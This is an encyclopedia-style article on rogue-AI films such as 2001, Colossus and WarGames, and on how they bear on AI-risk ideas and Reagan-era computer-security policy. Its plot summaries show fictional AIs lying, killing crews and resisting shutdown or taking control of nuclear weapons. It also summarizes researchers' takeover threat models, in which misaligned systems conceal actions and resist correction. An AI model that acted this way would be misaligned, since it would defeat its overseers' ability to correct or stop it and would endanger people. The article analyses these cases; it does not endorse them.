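# Rogue superintelligence in popular cinema and its influence on ideas of AI risk

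## What a rogue superintelligence film is

A rogue superintelligence film is one in which a machine becomes more capable than the people who built it, stops obeying them and endangers humanity. Well-known examples include *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *The Terminator* (1984), *The Matrix* (1999) and *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015). Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot" more than a century ago, already showed robots rising against their makers. Journalists, politicians and researchers now cite these films and borrow some technical terms when they argue about real artificial intelligence.

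Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. This is a higher standard than artificial general intelligence, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Many film machines don't meet the definition of superintelligence. For example, HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*, outwits most of its crew but can't stop one astronaut from disconnecting it by hand.

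A rogue AI pursues its own ends against the will of the people whose job is to control it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes rogue AIs as systems that pursue goals against our interests. Only the second definition could cover a robot army that kills on a tyrant's orders, since the army acts against most people's interests but is still under someone's control.

Policy documents more often use the term "loss of control". The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), people may cede control passively, or AI systems may actively undermine it in pursuit of their own goals. Films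 nearly always depict the active kind, presumably because characters have no enemy to fight when a society gradually hands over its decisions.

An existential risk is a danger that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what people intend. The word also names the result, so a "misaligned" system is one whose goals conflict with those intentions. This definition leaves open whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. AI governance covers the laws, agencies, treaties and company rules that direct how people build and use AI, and it includes the EU code.

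### The recurring plot

Most of these films tell the same story in about six steps. *I, Robot* (2004), in which a Chicago detective investigates a robot manufacturer in 2035, includes all of them.

1. People hand a machine power in order to solve a problem. The manufacturer wants helpful, harmless household robots, so it builds three laws of protection and obedience into them and links the newest models to a central computer, VIKI.
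2. The machine gains independence. VIKI's understanding of the laws grows beyond anything its designers foresaw.
3. It reinterprets its task, or starts to protect itself. VIKI concludes that people wage wars and poison their planet, and that a duty to protect humanity requires it to take charge and sacrifice some of them.
4. An attempt to switch it off fails. In this film the attempt hardly gets started: the scientist who wrote the laws sees the danger, but VIKI watches him too closely for him to raise the alarm.
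5. It attacks. The robots impose a curfew and fight people in the streets.
6. A small group of humans defeats it. The detective, a robot psychologist and one dissenting robot reach VIKI's core and destroy it.

The order varies. In *2001* the crew's plan to disconnect HAL comes before the killings and helps to provoke them, while *The Matrix* opens long after the humans have lost. In *Life, but not as we know it*, the media scholar Luke Goode (2018) found that such stories share a machine that becomes conscious, rebels against its creators and turns into something other than what they intended. It threatens them because they designed it to go beyond human limits. VIKI fits this only in part, since it insists to the end that it is following its laws. Goode also distinguishes between machines that rise up, as in *The Terminator*, those that run amok, as in *2001*, and those that outgrow people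 and become indifferent to them. *Her* (2013) is a borderline case for the genre, because its artificial companion leaves its user behind without any attack and there is nobody to defeat.

The machine very often looks human. *Position* (2024), a paper against exaggerated claims about artificial general intelligence, summarizes a 2021 study by Saffari and colleagues of the robots in the 134 highest-rated science-fiction films on IMDb. Of 108 robots with AI, 74 had a humanoid shape, and 68 of those could interact at an almost human level. The count doesn't cover the genre's bodiless computers, though even HAL has a voice and a red light that the camera can show. The study also describes a common plot in which people treat a self-aware machine that wants to survive as an inferior, then find that it surpasses them in mind and body. Giving a machine human feelings, motives or form is called anthropomorphism.

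Some of the six steps are there because an audience needs them. The psychologist James Cutting analyzed 150 popular English-language films from across 75 years, measuring features such as shot length, movement, music and conversation. In *Narrative theory and the dynamics of popular movies* (2016), he argues that such films have four acts. The setup introduces the characters and their goals. The complication derails those goals or forces new circumstances on the protagonist. The development broadens the story while the protagonist struggles, and in the climax the protagonist finally takes action. In the scheme Cutting builds on, each act takes up roughly a quarter of the running time. On this account, the familiar form lets viewers follow a complicated story quickly.

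The machine plot fits this structure easily. The handover is the setup, the machine's independence is the complication, the failed shutdown is the development, and the machine's attack and defeat are the climax. The structure also suggests which steps a screenwriter can cut. The handover can shrink to a line of backstory. The reinterpretation can be dropped, and in many films it nearly is. The machine wakes up and wants people dead, and few viewers ask for its reasoning. The break with its makers has to stay, because without it nothing goes wrong. The shutdown has to fail, because a successful one would end the film too early. The final struggle also has to be one that people could win, because a machine advanced enough to defeat humanity in an afternoon, with no warning, would leave the second half of the film empty. The long, winnable war in these films is weak evidence of what their makers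 expect from real AI, because the plot would need it whatever they expected.

### The danger that researchers describe

The scenario that AI risk researchers describe has no villain. Developers train a system toward a goal, but the goal they specify only approximates the one they have in mind. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this goal misspecification and cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers grew more persuasive to the people checking them, although the answers were no more accurate. In a weak system, this is a nuisance. A system far more capable than people would pursue a flawed goal with great skill, and almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since it cannot finish its task if it is switched off. It might therefore conceal its actions, give false information or resist correction. People could lose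 control of their future, or die, because they were in its way or because it could use the resources they depend on. None of this requires the system to hate people or fear death. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) notes that serious authors on the subject stress the danger of indifferent AI more than that of aggressively hostile AI.

According to the *International AI Safety Report*, a full loss of control over AI would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives it access and opportunity. Experts disagree widely about the odds. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports evidence that today's systems use limited abilities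 to undermine control in certain scenarios, but this is evidence about components of the danger, not about a full loss of control.

The researchers' scenario has the same handover of power and failed shutdown as the film plot, but the AI's motive is different and the scenario doesn't require robots or a battle. However, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* does describe a struggle between humans and rogue AIs, which might last a long time because power takes time to accumulate. Researchers have argued for years about how badly the films misrepresent the danger and whether that does any harm.

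### Reflecting fears, causing beliefs, supplying images

People who say these films "influence" ideas about AI can mean different things, and they often switch between meanings in the same paragraph.

They may mean that films reflect fears that already exist. Goode reads *R.U.R.* and *Metropolis* (1927) as responses to the industrial conflicts of their day, and *The Terminator* as a product of home computers and the late Cold War. Susan Sontag made the classic argument for this view in "The Imagination of Disaster", a 1965 essay on science-fiction cinema. According to a Slate (2013) article on 1950s monster films, she thought that people lived between "unremitting banality and inconceivable terror", and that science fiction offered an escape from the banality, with last-minute happy endings, and made the terror feel normal. If that is right, the fear would exist without the films, which might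 even dull it.

The fear in these films may be tied to a hope. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four pairs of hopes and fears. For example, the hope for a life free of work is paired with the fear of becoming redundant, and the hope of using AI to gain power over others is paired with the fear that the AI will turn against us. Which half of a pair comes true depends on control over the AI. The pair about power fits the opening of the film plot well, because the machine that rebels is usually one that somebody wanted for its power.

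A stronger claim is that films cause beliefs about AI that viewers would not otherwise hold. *My Boss the Computer* (2021), a study of attitudes to automated management, states that fiction has greatly influenced public perception of AI and lists *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, *WarGames*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and *Ex Machina*, but concedes that the empirical evidence is contradictory. It also cites work by Neri and Cozman on a rival cause, cautious statements from figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, which could change how people judge the risk. The causal claim matters most for policy. *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* argues that perceptions of AI, even ones quite detached from the technology, can influence how people develop, deploy and regulate it, so if films produce those perceptions, screenwriters can indirectly influence regulation.

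The remaining, more modest possibility is that films may supply words and images for beliefs that people hold for other reasons. *Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science Fiction in HCI Literature* (2018), a review of how research on human-computer interaction uses science fiction, quotes a study whose participants gave their impressions of the term AI. Most of them described watching science-fiction films. Their answers show what the term brought to mind, but not whether they expected a film's events to happen. Similarly, Goode observes that some journalists use Skynet, the computer that seeks to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, as shorthand for the threat from advanced AI, while others use the name to mock people who have fallen for the hype, so hearing someone say it does not reveal what that person believes.

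Images can still influence public discussion. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) argues that science fiction helps the public reason about scenarios, so people can dismiss unfounded fears and consider fears that sound far-fetched. For example, someone who already distrusted automated weapons may find it easier to say so after seeing *The Terminator*.

More than one of these accounts can be true. A film can take up a fear from one decade, pass it to some viewers in the next and give others a name for it. The accounts are hard to tell apart because under each of them we would expect popular films about dangerous AI and popular worry about AI to appear together. If films reflect fears, studios make AI films when audiences are already uneasy. If films cause beliefs, the unease follows the release. If films supply images, the unease has other sources and people describe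 it in the language of the film. An outside event, such as a striking new product or a public warning from a famous scientist, could also lead to both more films and more worry, even if neither affected the other.

Comparing viewers with non-viewers is difficult because there are few non-viewers. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of opinion in eight countries, cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. In a sample of 1,000 people, that would be about 190, and they probably differ from everyone else in age or taste as well. Surveys also tend to group sources together. The same paper mentions another poll in which 58% said they got information about AI from movies, television and social media, but that figure doesn't separate films from news clips.

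*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that most people worried more about concrete matters such as losing jobs than about existential risk, and that experts' public statements can raise awareness of existential threats. Films have depicted extermination for decades, so the first finding counts against the view that audiences simply absorb the plot. It does not refute the claim that films influence people's fears about AI, because nobody knows how many people would have worried about extinction if the films had never existed.

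To measure how a film influences beliefs about AI, researchers need to know what people believed before they saw it, or to choose at random who sees it. Many studies instead use science-fiction exposure, meaning how much science fiction a person has seen, which is usually self-reported. The weakness of this measure is that people who already fear AI may seek out films about it, and may remember them better when surveyed.

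## From robot revolt to the computer that takes command, 1920–1970

The machines in the earliest of these stories are workers. Čapek took the word "robot" from *robota*, the Czech for forced labor, and the robots of *R.U.R.* (1920) are artificial people made from synthetic flesh. A company sells them as cheap labor, and governments buy them as soldiers. Humans stop working, then stop having children. The robots organize and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They win by numbers and strength, but they don't know how to make more robots because the manager's wife has burned the formula.

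Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) has a single robot, in a city where laborers tend machines underground for the benefit of the owners above. The city's master orders an inventor to give the robot the face of Maria, a woman the workers trust, to discredit her. The inventor hates the master and secretly uses the robot to wreck the city instead. It goads the workers into smashing the machines, which floods their own homes, and they then burn the robot at the stake. The robot does what the inventor wants throughout, so it is not a rogue AI. The film treats the conflict as a labor dispute and ends with the master and the foreman shaking hands.

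### From labor to intellect

Electronic computers gave people a different worry. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing warned that a thinking machine might think better than we do. Wilks (2019) discusses this warning alongside HAL in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing supposed that people might keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", though they would still feel humbled. Elsewhere that year he was gloomier, predicting that machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and saying that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser (2012) includes this passage in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

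I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked under Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime code-breaking center. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people, which today's researchers would call alignment.

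Good returned to the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Its best-known passage, which Virginia Tech reprints, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. This is close to the current meaning of superintelligence. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good still wanted somebody to build it, and the paper's abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

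### HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick consulted I. J. Good while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which a computer called HAL runs almost everything aboard Discovery One, a spaceship carrying five astronauts to Jupiter. David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and the other three are in hibernation. Officials on Earth have told HAL that the real purpose of the voyage is to follow up the discovery of an alien monolith on the Moon, but have kept it from Bowman and Poole. The audience does not learn that HAL knew until after the computer is shut down.

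The trouble starts when HAL tells Bowman that it can't shake the suspicion that something about the mission is odd. Moments later it reports that a unit in the ship's antenna is about to fail. Bowman goes out in a one-person pod, brings the unit back and finds nothing wrong with it. HAL suggests reinstalling it and waiting for it to fail. Mission Control then reports that an identical computer on Earth disagrees with HAL, and HAL blames the discrepancy on human error.

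Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod, where they think HAL can't hear them, but HAL reads their lips through the window. They agree to disconnect its higher functions if the unit turns out to be working. Bowman points out that nobody has ever disconnected a 9000 computer and wonders how HAL would react.

When Poole goes out to put the unit back, HAL takes over his pod and kills him with it. Bowman leaves in another pod to recover the body, forgetting his helmet, and HAL meanwhile switches off life support for the three sleeping astronauts. It refuses to let Bowman back in because the mission is "too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it". Bowman blows off the pod's door, crosses a few meters of vacuum to the emergency airlock, and goes to the computer's core, where he removes its modules one by one. HAL pleads, says that it is afraid, and regresses to its earliest training,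 ending with the song "Daisy Bell". USC's *2001*, a short commentary on this scene, likens Bowman's nearly wordless work to HAL's silent killing of the crew, with human and computer trading places. Four of the five astronauts are dead, but Turing's remedy of switching off the machine has worked because a person could still reach the computer's core.

### Three accounts of the motive

Nobody in the film explains why HAL kills crew members. The one strong clue comes after HAL is shut down, when a recorded message tells Bowman that only HAL knew the mission's purpose. The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* quotes Kubrick telling an interviewer that HAL had "an acute emotional crisis" because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. That fits a computer that boasts of its model's perfect record and blames people for its own mistake, but it does not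 explain why HAL made the mistake.

Arthur C. Clarke, who developed the story with Kubrick, did explain HAL's breakdown in the novel he published soon after the film's release. HAL exists to report information accurately, but its orders require it to hide the mission's purpose from two people it works with every day. LitCharts' *2001* quotes Clarke's phrase for this, "living a lie". The strain causes HAL to make errors, the errors lead to the threat of disconnection, and HAL believes disconnection would be death. According to LitCharts' summary of the chapter, HAL might have endured the lying if nobody had threatened to disconnect it. The novel's events also differ from the film's. In the novel, Earth orders the disconnection, and HAL kills the hibernating crew members by opening the airlocks while Bowman is trying to wake them.

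The sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact* (1984), which Peter Hyams based on Clarke's sequel novel, follows Clarke's explanation. HAL's designer, Dr. Chandra, restarts the computer and traces the disaster to a conflict between its basic purpose of reporting information accurately, without concealment, and its orders to keep the monolith secret. With the crew dead, HAL could obey both, since there would be nobody left to deceive. In the novel the orders come from Heywood Floyd, a senior space official, while in the film the White House is to blame. HAL then works normally and sacrifices itself to save another crew. People who saw both films when they were released had sixteen years to think of HAL as a murderer before learning that it had been badly instructed.

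The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1996), in *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, considered whether insanity, brainwashing or duress could excuse HAL's killings, and found self-defense the most promising plea. That plea is weakened by the fact that Bowman removes HAL's memory modules without smashing them, so the astronauts were planning something closer to an indefinite coma than a murder. If HAL's trainers never told it that it could wake up again, its ignorance might count in its favor. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without it, which would put it in the same dilemma as a person who values a mission above everything else.

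Dennett was more critical of HAL's supposed infallibility. A heuristic program, the kind HAL's name refers to, saves time by cutting its searches short, so it must sometimes be wrong. Turing had made a related point in 1946: "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent." On this view, a single error alarms the astronauts because they misunderstand what an intelligent machine is like.

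Kubrick's explanation suggests that the danger lies in giving a machine something like pride, while Clarke's places it with the officials who gave HAL incompatible orders and told nobody on board. In NPR's *Cineplexity*, a film discussion broadcast in September 2026, the science correspondent Geoff Brumfiel cited HAL as a machine with unintended consequences despite its creators' best intentions. Clarke's version blames the humans more, because they had deliberately given HAL a secret to keep. Someone who has seen only the 1968 film has little reason to consider either explanation and could easily take HAL for a plain villain. The American Film Institute ranks HAL 13th among cinema's greatest villains.

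### What the experts contributed

In comments that appear in Far Out's *Stanley Kubrick once explained the purpose of HAL in '2001'*, Kubrick described the film as conveying a world that would "soon" contain machines as intelligent as people or more so, with the same emotional potential. The journalist Simson Garfinkel reported in *Wired* in 1997 that Kubrick and Clarke had tried to make HAL as advanced as they thought a computer could be by 2001. Their forecast was respectable at the time, when Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, was also predicting rapid progress. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

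Marvin Minsky, who advised Kubrick and later founded MIT's AI laboratory, was more cautious about language. He recalled the consultation in a 2011 Web of Stories interview, *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick first came to ask about computer graphics, though in the end artists drew the ship's flickering displays by hand. He told Minsky almost nothing about the plot but wanted the background to be right, and asked whether computers would speak coherently by 2001. Minsky expected them to speak clearly but doubted that they would understand much of what they were saying. HAL has the clear voice Minsky expected, but the plot depends on it also understanding everything people say, even when it has to read their lips through glass.

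Good's contribution is harder to establish. Obituaries in The Independent and The Guardian confirm that Kubrick consulted him, and a photograph shows him at the studio during production. Virginia Tech suggests that HAL "presumably" owed much to Good's mind, but this is a guess. HAL designs no successor and gets no cleverer during the voyage, so the film leaves out the idea that made Good famous among AI researchers. According to The Independent, Good mostly thought computers were a marvelous tool and only occasionally suspected that they might become dangerous. His link with *2001* shows that the film and the early theory of superintelligence came from the same small circle of people, but it is poor evidence that the theory produced the plot.

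### Colossus

*Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) comes much closer to what Good described, although it is based on a 1966 novel by D. F. Jones, a former Royal Navy commander, and no known evidence connects Jones with Good's paper. Colossus controls the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies, and the President proudly calls it the perfect defense system. This time the builders have deliberately left no way to switch the machine off. Charles Forbin's team has installed it inside the Rocky Mountains with its own nuclear reactor and surrounded it with deadly radiation so that no enemy can tamper with it. Once it is running, Forbin can't get in either.

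Colossus immediately announces that there is another system, Guardian, which the Soviet Union has secretly built as a counterpart, and asks for a link to it. The President agrees, hoping to find out what the Soviet machine can do. The Soviets also agree. The two computers begin with simple multiplication, which amuses everyone, but soon they are exchanging mathematics far beyond human understanding in a language no one can interpret.

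Fearing for their secrets, the two governments cut the connection. The machines demand it back, and when the leaders refuse, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. The leaders hurriedly restore the link. Colossus shoots down the missile heading for Texas, but the American missile destroys a Soviet oil field and a nearby town. Both governments lie to the press, the Americans claiming that a test missile veered off course and the Soviets blaming a meteorite.

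From here on, the humans have to plot against the computers in secret. Forbin meets Guardian's designer, but the computers find out and threaten Moscow to make Soviet agents shoot the designer. Colossus watches Forbin constantly, but he persuades it to give him privacy in bed with a colleague, Dr. Cleo Markham, who pretends to be his mistress and carries messages to the others.

Programmers try to overload Colossus with a doctored test program, but it notices and has them executed. Meanwhile the two governments start replacing the triggers in their warheads with fakes, a job they expect to take three years. When Colossus orders them to aim the missiles at countries it doesn't yet control, they welcome the chance to work faster. Colossus has been watching all along, and it detonates two missiles, killing thousands, so that people will learn not to interfere.

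In the last scenes of *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the computer Colossus addresses the whole world and offers a choice between "the peace of plenty and content, or the peace of unburied dead". It has planned a larger computer complex on Crete, whose 500,000 inhabitants will have to leave. It tells Forbin that people will come to regard it with love. Forbin answers "Never!" and the film ends with the machine in charge, without the usual human victory.

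Colossus does all this to achieve the goal its builders gave it, which was to prevent war. Wars come from governments with weapons, so a machine that commands every arsenal can stop them. If people disconnected the machine, they could start a war afterward, so it has to prevent disconnection. Killing a few thousand people to deter sabotage makes sense if the alternative is a nuclear exchange that kills millions. Colossus never needs to turn against its purpose or hate anyone. Its builders also cared about people governing themselves, but they took that for granted and never made it part of the task. VIKI reasons in much the same way in *I, Robot*, released 34 years later.

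The story of Colossus is closer to the researchers' scenario than HAL's is. The sabotage fails because every precaution against Soviet attack also protects the computer from Forbin. Unlike the researchers' hypothetical system, though, Colossus boasts, lectures and looks forward to being loved, which gives the audience a tyrant to resent. A system that simply optimized for peace would have a use for affection only if it were an easier way to keep people quiet.

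### Computers and nuclear weapons in the 1960s

The handover in *Colossus* completes a trend toward automation that had already begun in air defense. From the late 1950s the US Air Force ran SAGE, a network of large computers that combined radar reports and helped guide interceptor aircraft toward enemy bombers, but people still decided whether to fire. Jones's novel removes those people. Its President is eager to give up the burden of deciding, while Forbin has doubts.

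Kubrick had similar doubts about nuclear safeguards. In an interview recorded in November 1965 and presented in The Marginalian's *November 27, 1965* (2013), he acknowledged the effort put into imagining and preventing accidents, but doubted that people could imagine every possibility. He thought strategists' scenarios were never as inventive as reality. He was talking about bombs, not HAL, but he was then preparing a film in which planners fail to foresee how a secret will affect their computer.

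Computer companies helped both productions. IBM advised on *2001* and, after learning that the plot included a homicidal computer, agreed to be associated with the film as long as it made clear that the equipment that failed was not IBM's. Control Data Corporation lent *Colossus* $4.8 million worth of working computers, each prominently bearing the company's name, and technicians to run them. Guards stayed on the set overnight. Universal promoted the film as "science-fact". In 1970 few people outside laboratories and large organizations had seen a computer up close, so the machines in *Colossus* may have been the first real computers many viewers had watched at work.

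Few people saw *Colossus* in theaters. Those that *Variety* tracked took in about $309,000, against a budget of $2 million. Any wide influence on public ideas of AI must have come later, through television and video, or indirectly through other filmmakers. *2001* was a far bigger event. In *The Film Director as Superstar*, Gelmis called it the most controversial film of 1968 and put its final cost at $10.5 million. The public therefore knew *2001*'s computer, which one astronaut could disconnect, long before most people saw a film about one that nobody could shut down. The idea of a machine in command of nuclear missiles did not reach a mass audience until *WarGames* and Skynet.

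## Military computers on screen and a president's response, 1983–2004

*WarGames* (1983) opens in a missile silo, where two Air Force officers receive an order to launch and one of them refuses to turn his key. The order is part of an exercise, in which 22% of the crews fail to fire. Officials at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, respond by replacing the crews with a computer called WOPR. It has spent years playing simulated nuclear wars to find out how to win one.

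In *WarGames* (1983), David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, finds the military computer WOPR by accident. He wants to try a company's unreleased games, so he programs his computer to dial every telephone number in the company's home town, and one call reaches a machine with a list of games. Its designer, Stephen Falken, has left a secret way in, and David guesses the password, the name of Falken's dead son. He picks "Global Thermonuclear War", plays the Soviet side and aims at Las Vegas and Seattle. NORAD's screens show incoming missiles until the staff work out that the attack isn't real. David hangs up, but WOPR goes on playing because the game isn't over.

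When David later asks WOPR whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" Its task is to win, and it would act the same way in either case. It shows NORAD's officers a Soviet build-up that isn't happening, and they put real forces on alert. David tracks down Falken, and together they persuade the commanding general not to retaliate against the simulated attack.

WOPR then tries to launch the missiles itself, guessing the launch code character by character. Nobody dares shut it down, because the computers in the silos would treat NORAD's silence as a sign that the Soviets had destroyed it, and would fire. David gets WOPR to play tic-tac-toe against itself. Every game ends in a draw, as it must when neither side makes a mistake. WOPR then runs through all its nuclear war plans, finds no winner, and stops. It concludes that "the only winning move is not to play," which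 Rogoway, in *The Movie War Games Inspired President Reagan To Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, picks out as the film's most memorable line.

WOPR's builders wanted the country to survive, but the goal they gave it was to win a war, and it pursues that goal competently without knowing what a war is. This is a clear case of what researchers call goal misspecification, with no part played by pride, as in Kubrick's HAL, or a wish to be loved, as in Colossus. In other respects WOPR is far from superintelligent, since a teenager has to show it that tic-tac-toe is pointless. The happy ending also depends on the particular goal. A machine built to win has a reason to stop once it learns that nobody can. Colossus's goal was to prevent war, which it could do, so the same lesson would not have made it give up power.

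The worry about automation had some basis. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lawrence Lasker, who wrote the film with Walter Parkes, recalled a visit to NORAD. Its commander, General James Hartinger, liked their message about keeping humans in the loop. He told them that the Defense Department kept pressing him to take people out of it to speed everything up, and that there had been false alarms. Rogoway notes that the film opened three years to the day after one of the worst, when a faulty 46-cent part made it look as if thousands of Soviet missiles were coming.

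Unlike *Colossus*, *WarGames* was a hit in theaters. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings*, it earned more than $125 million worldwide and received three Academy Award nominations.

### From RAND to Camp David

While they were writing, Lasker and Parkes weren't sure that a stranger could dial into a military computer. Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a think tank that did research for the Air Force, and RAND put them in touch with Willis Ware, an engineer who had helped design NORAD's software. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, Ware told them that NORAD's computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home on weekends, and anyone who dialed the right number could get in.

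Ware had long worried about this. In April 1967, shortly before the Pentagon began building ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, he gave a paper warning that once many people could reach a computer from unprotected places, a skilled intruder could break into one part of a network and move through the rest. ARPANET's chief scientist asked his superiors not to burden the project with a security requirement. He thought the Russians were decades away from building anything similar.

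The film reached President Ronald Reagan through a family friendship. He and his wife Nancy had often dined at the home of Lasker's parents, an actress and a film producer, when Lasker was a child. Shortly before the film opened, Lasker saw Mrs. Reagan in a motorcade on a Santa Monica freeway, signaled that he would call her, and arranged a screening.

Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told MEL Magazine that everyone was quiet at the end until Mrs. Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" The president's doctor said yes, he had done it himself, referring to the scene in which the film's hero, David, uses the ring from a soda can to get a free call from a payphone.

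In Kaplan's account, on the Wednesday after he saw *WarGames*, Reagan met with cabinet members, military chiefs and sixteen members of Congress to discuss a new missile and arms talks. He asked whether anyone had seen the film and told them the whole plot, while some of the legislators tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like this could really happen. A week later, Vessey answered, "Mr. President, the problem is much worse than you think." Fifteen months after the question, on September 17, 1984, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which set a national policy for the security of telecommunications and computers.

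The records support much of this story. The Reagan Library's list of films confirms the screening, and the White House's *Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) lists meetings with members of Congress about arms control on both June 7 and June 8. An earlier account, the Los Angeles Times' *The Reagan Presidency* (1991), also says Reagan abandoned his cue cards to tell congressmen the plot, marveling that the boy "had tied into NORAD!" But it places the scene two days after the screening, when the *Daily Diary* shows no such meeting, and it doesn't mention a question to Vessey. Reagan's own *Diary Entry* (1983) for June 8 covers the congressional meeting but mentions neither the film nor the question. The exchange with Vessey therefore rests mainly on Kaplan's research. His 2016 newspaper article, which The Loop excerpted in *‘WarGames’ and cybersecurity’s debt to a hollywood hack*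 (2016), describes the story as drawn from interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library.

### How much the film had to do with the directive

Some officials knew that government computer systems were vulnerable before the president saw *WarGames*. Vessey could answer within a week because his staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense who had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Latham already knew how easily a skilled intruder could get into such systems, because American spies had been breaking into Soviet systems for years. The NSA's director had also set up a Computer Security Center toward the end of the Carter presidency, well before the film came out.

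CIA papers show how the directive took shape. The agency's copy of a September draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), came with a note on its origin. A National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on August 29, less than three months after Reagan's question, and worked from an NSA draft. The note warned that including computers "significantly changes the scope" of the policy. Neither the note nor the September draft mentions the film.

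The timing fits Kaplan's story, and so does the addition of computers, which a worried president would have wanted. But the NSA had its own reasons to want computers included, and they were nearly removed. According to CIA correspondence (1983), which runs into February 1984, the CIA's deputy director got the draft cut back to communications alone. The NSA then produced a new version containing, in the words of a CIA official, "all the things we were against in the earlier version". By then the film was eight months old, and the NSA's persistence probably did more than Reagan's memory of the film to keep computers in the text.

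Real hackers also made news in the summer of 1983, when the FBI identified the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Reagan's officials would therefore have had a reason to act by the autumn even if he had not watched *WarGames*.

The Los Angeles Times counted 183 weekends at Camp David during Reagan's presidency, usually with two films each, so *WarGames* was one of more than 300 films shown there. Hardly any of the others are linked to a directive in anyone's memoirs. With that many films and decisions, a few would match by chance. The case for *WarGames* is stronger because the link runs through named people, from Reagan to Vessey to Latham, who then drafted the directive. The most defensible conclusion is that the film got Reagan to ask about a weakness that specialists already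 knew about, and that his question gave them an opportunity to address it.

Ware's involvement suggests that the film was less an independent cause of concern than a way to spread an existing warning. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that Ware had warned the Defense Department for years without result, and that a Hollywood film proved a more effective way to raise the issue. David A. Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, uses the term "the WarGames effect" for cases in which experts advise on a film that then alarms people who had ignored them. People later told a similar story about President Joe Biden and a *Mission: Impossible* film.

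### What became of the thinking machine

Kaplan quotes Reagan as asking only whether "something like this" could happen. The plot contains two dangers, a boy who breaks into a military computer and a computer that can start a war. Kaplan interprets the question as being about break-ins, and Latham answered it that way. At Camp David, at least as Weinberg understood her, Mrs. Reagan asked about a computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster, but that version of the question never reached the Pentagon.

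The directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), describes computers and telecommunications as "highly susceptible to interception, unauthorized electronic access" and other exploitation, and lists foreign nations, terrorist groups and criminals as the likely culprits. These are all human threats, and the directive does not discuss machines that think or who may launch a missile. If WOPR had existed, an agency could have followed the directive fully and kept David out while still leaving the machine in control of the missiles.

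David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David, credits *WarGames* with much more. He told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw it, both superpowers took their systems offline and put more humans in the loop. The directive contains no such provision, and Lewis offers no other evidence. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. He says Reagan watched films for enjoyment and had formed those opinions before he came to Camp David. At most, *WarGames* reinforced a view he already held. Weinberg's denial doesn't cover computer security, where the case that the film influenced policy is stronger.

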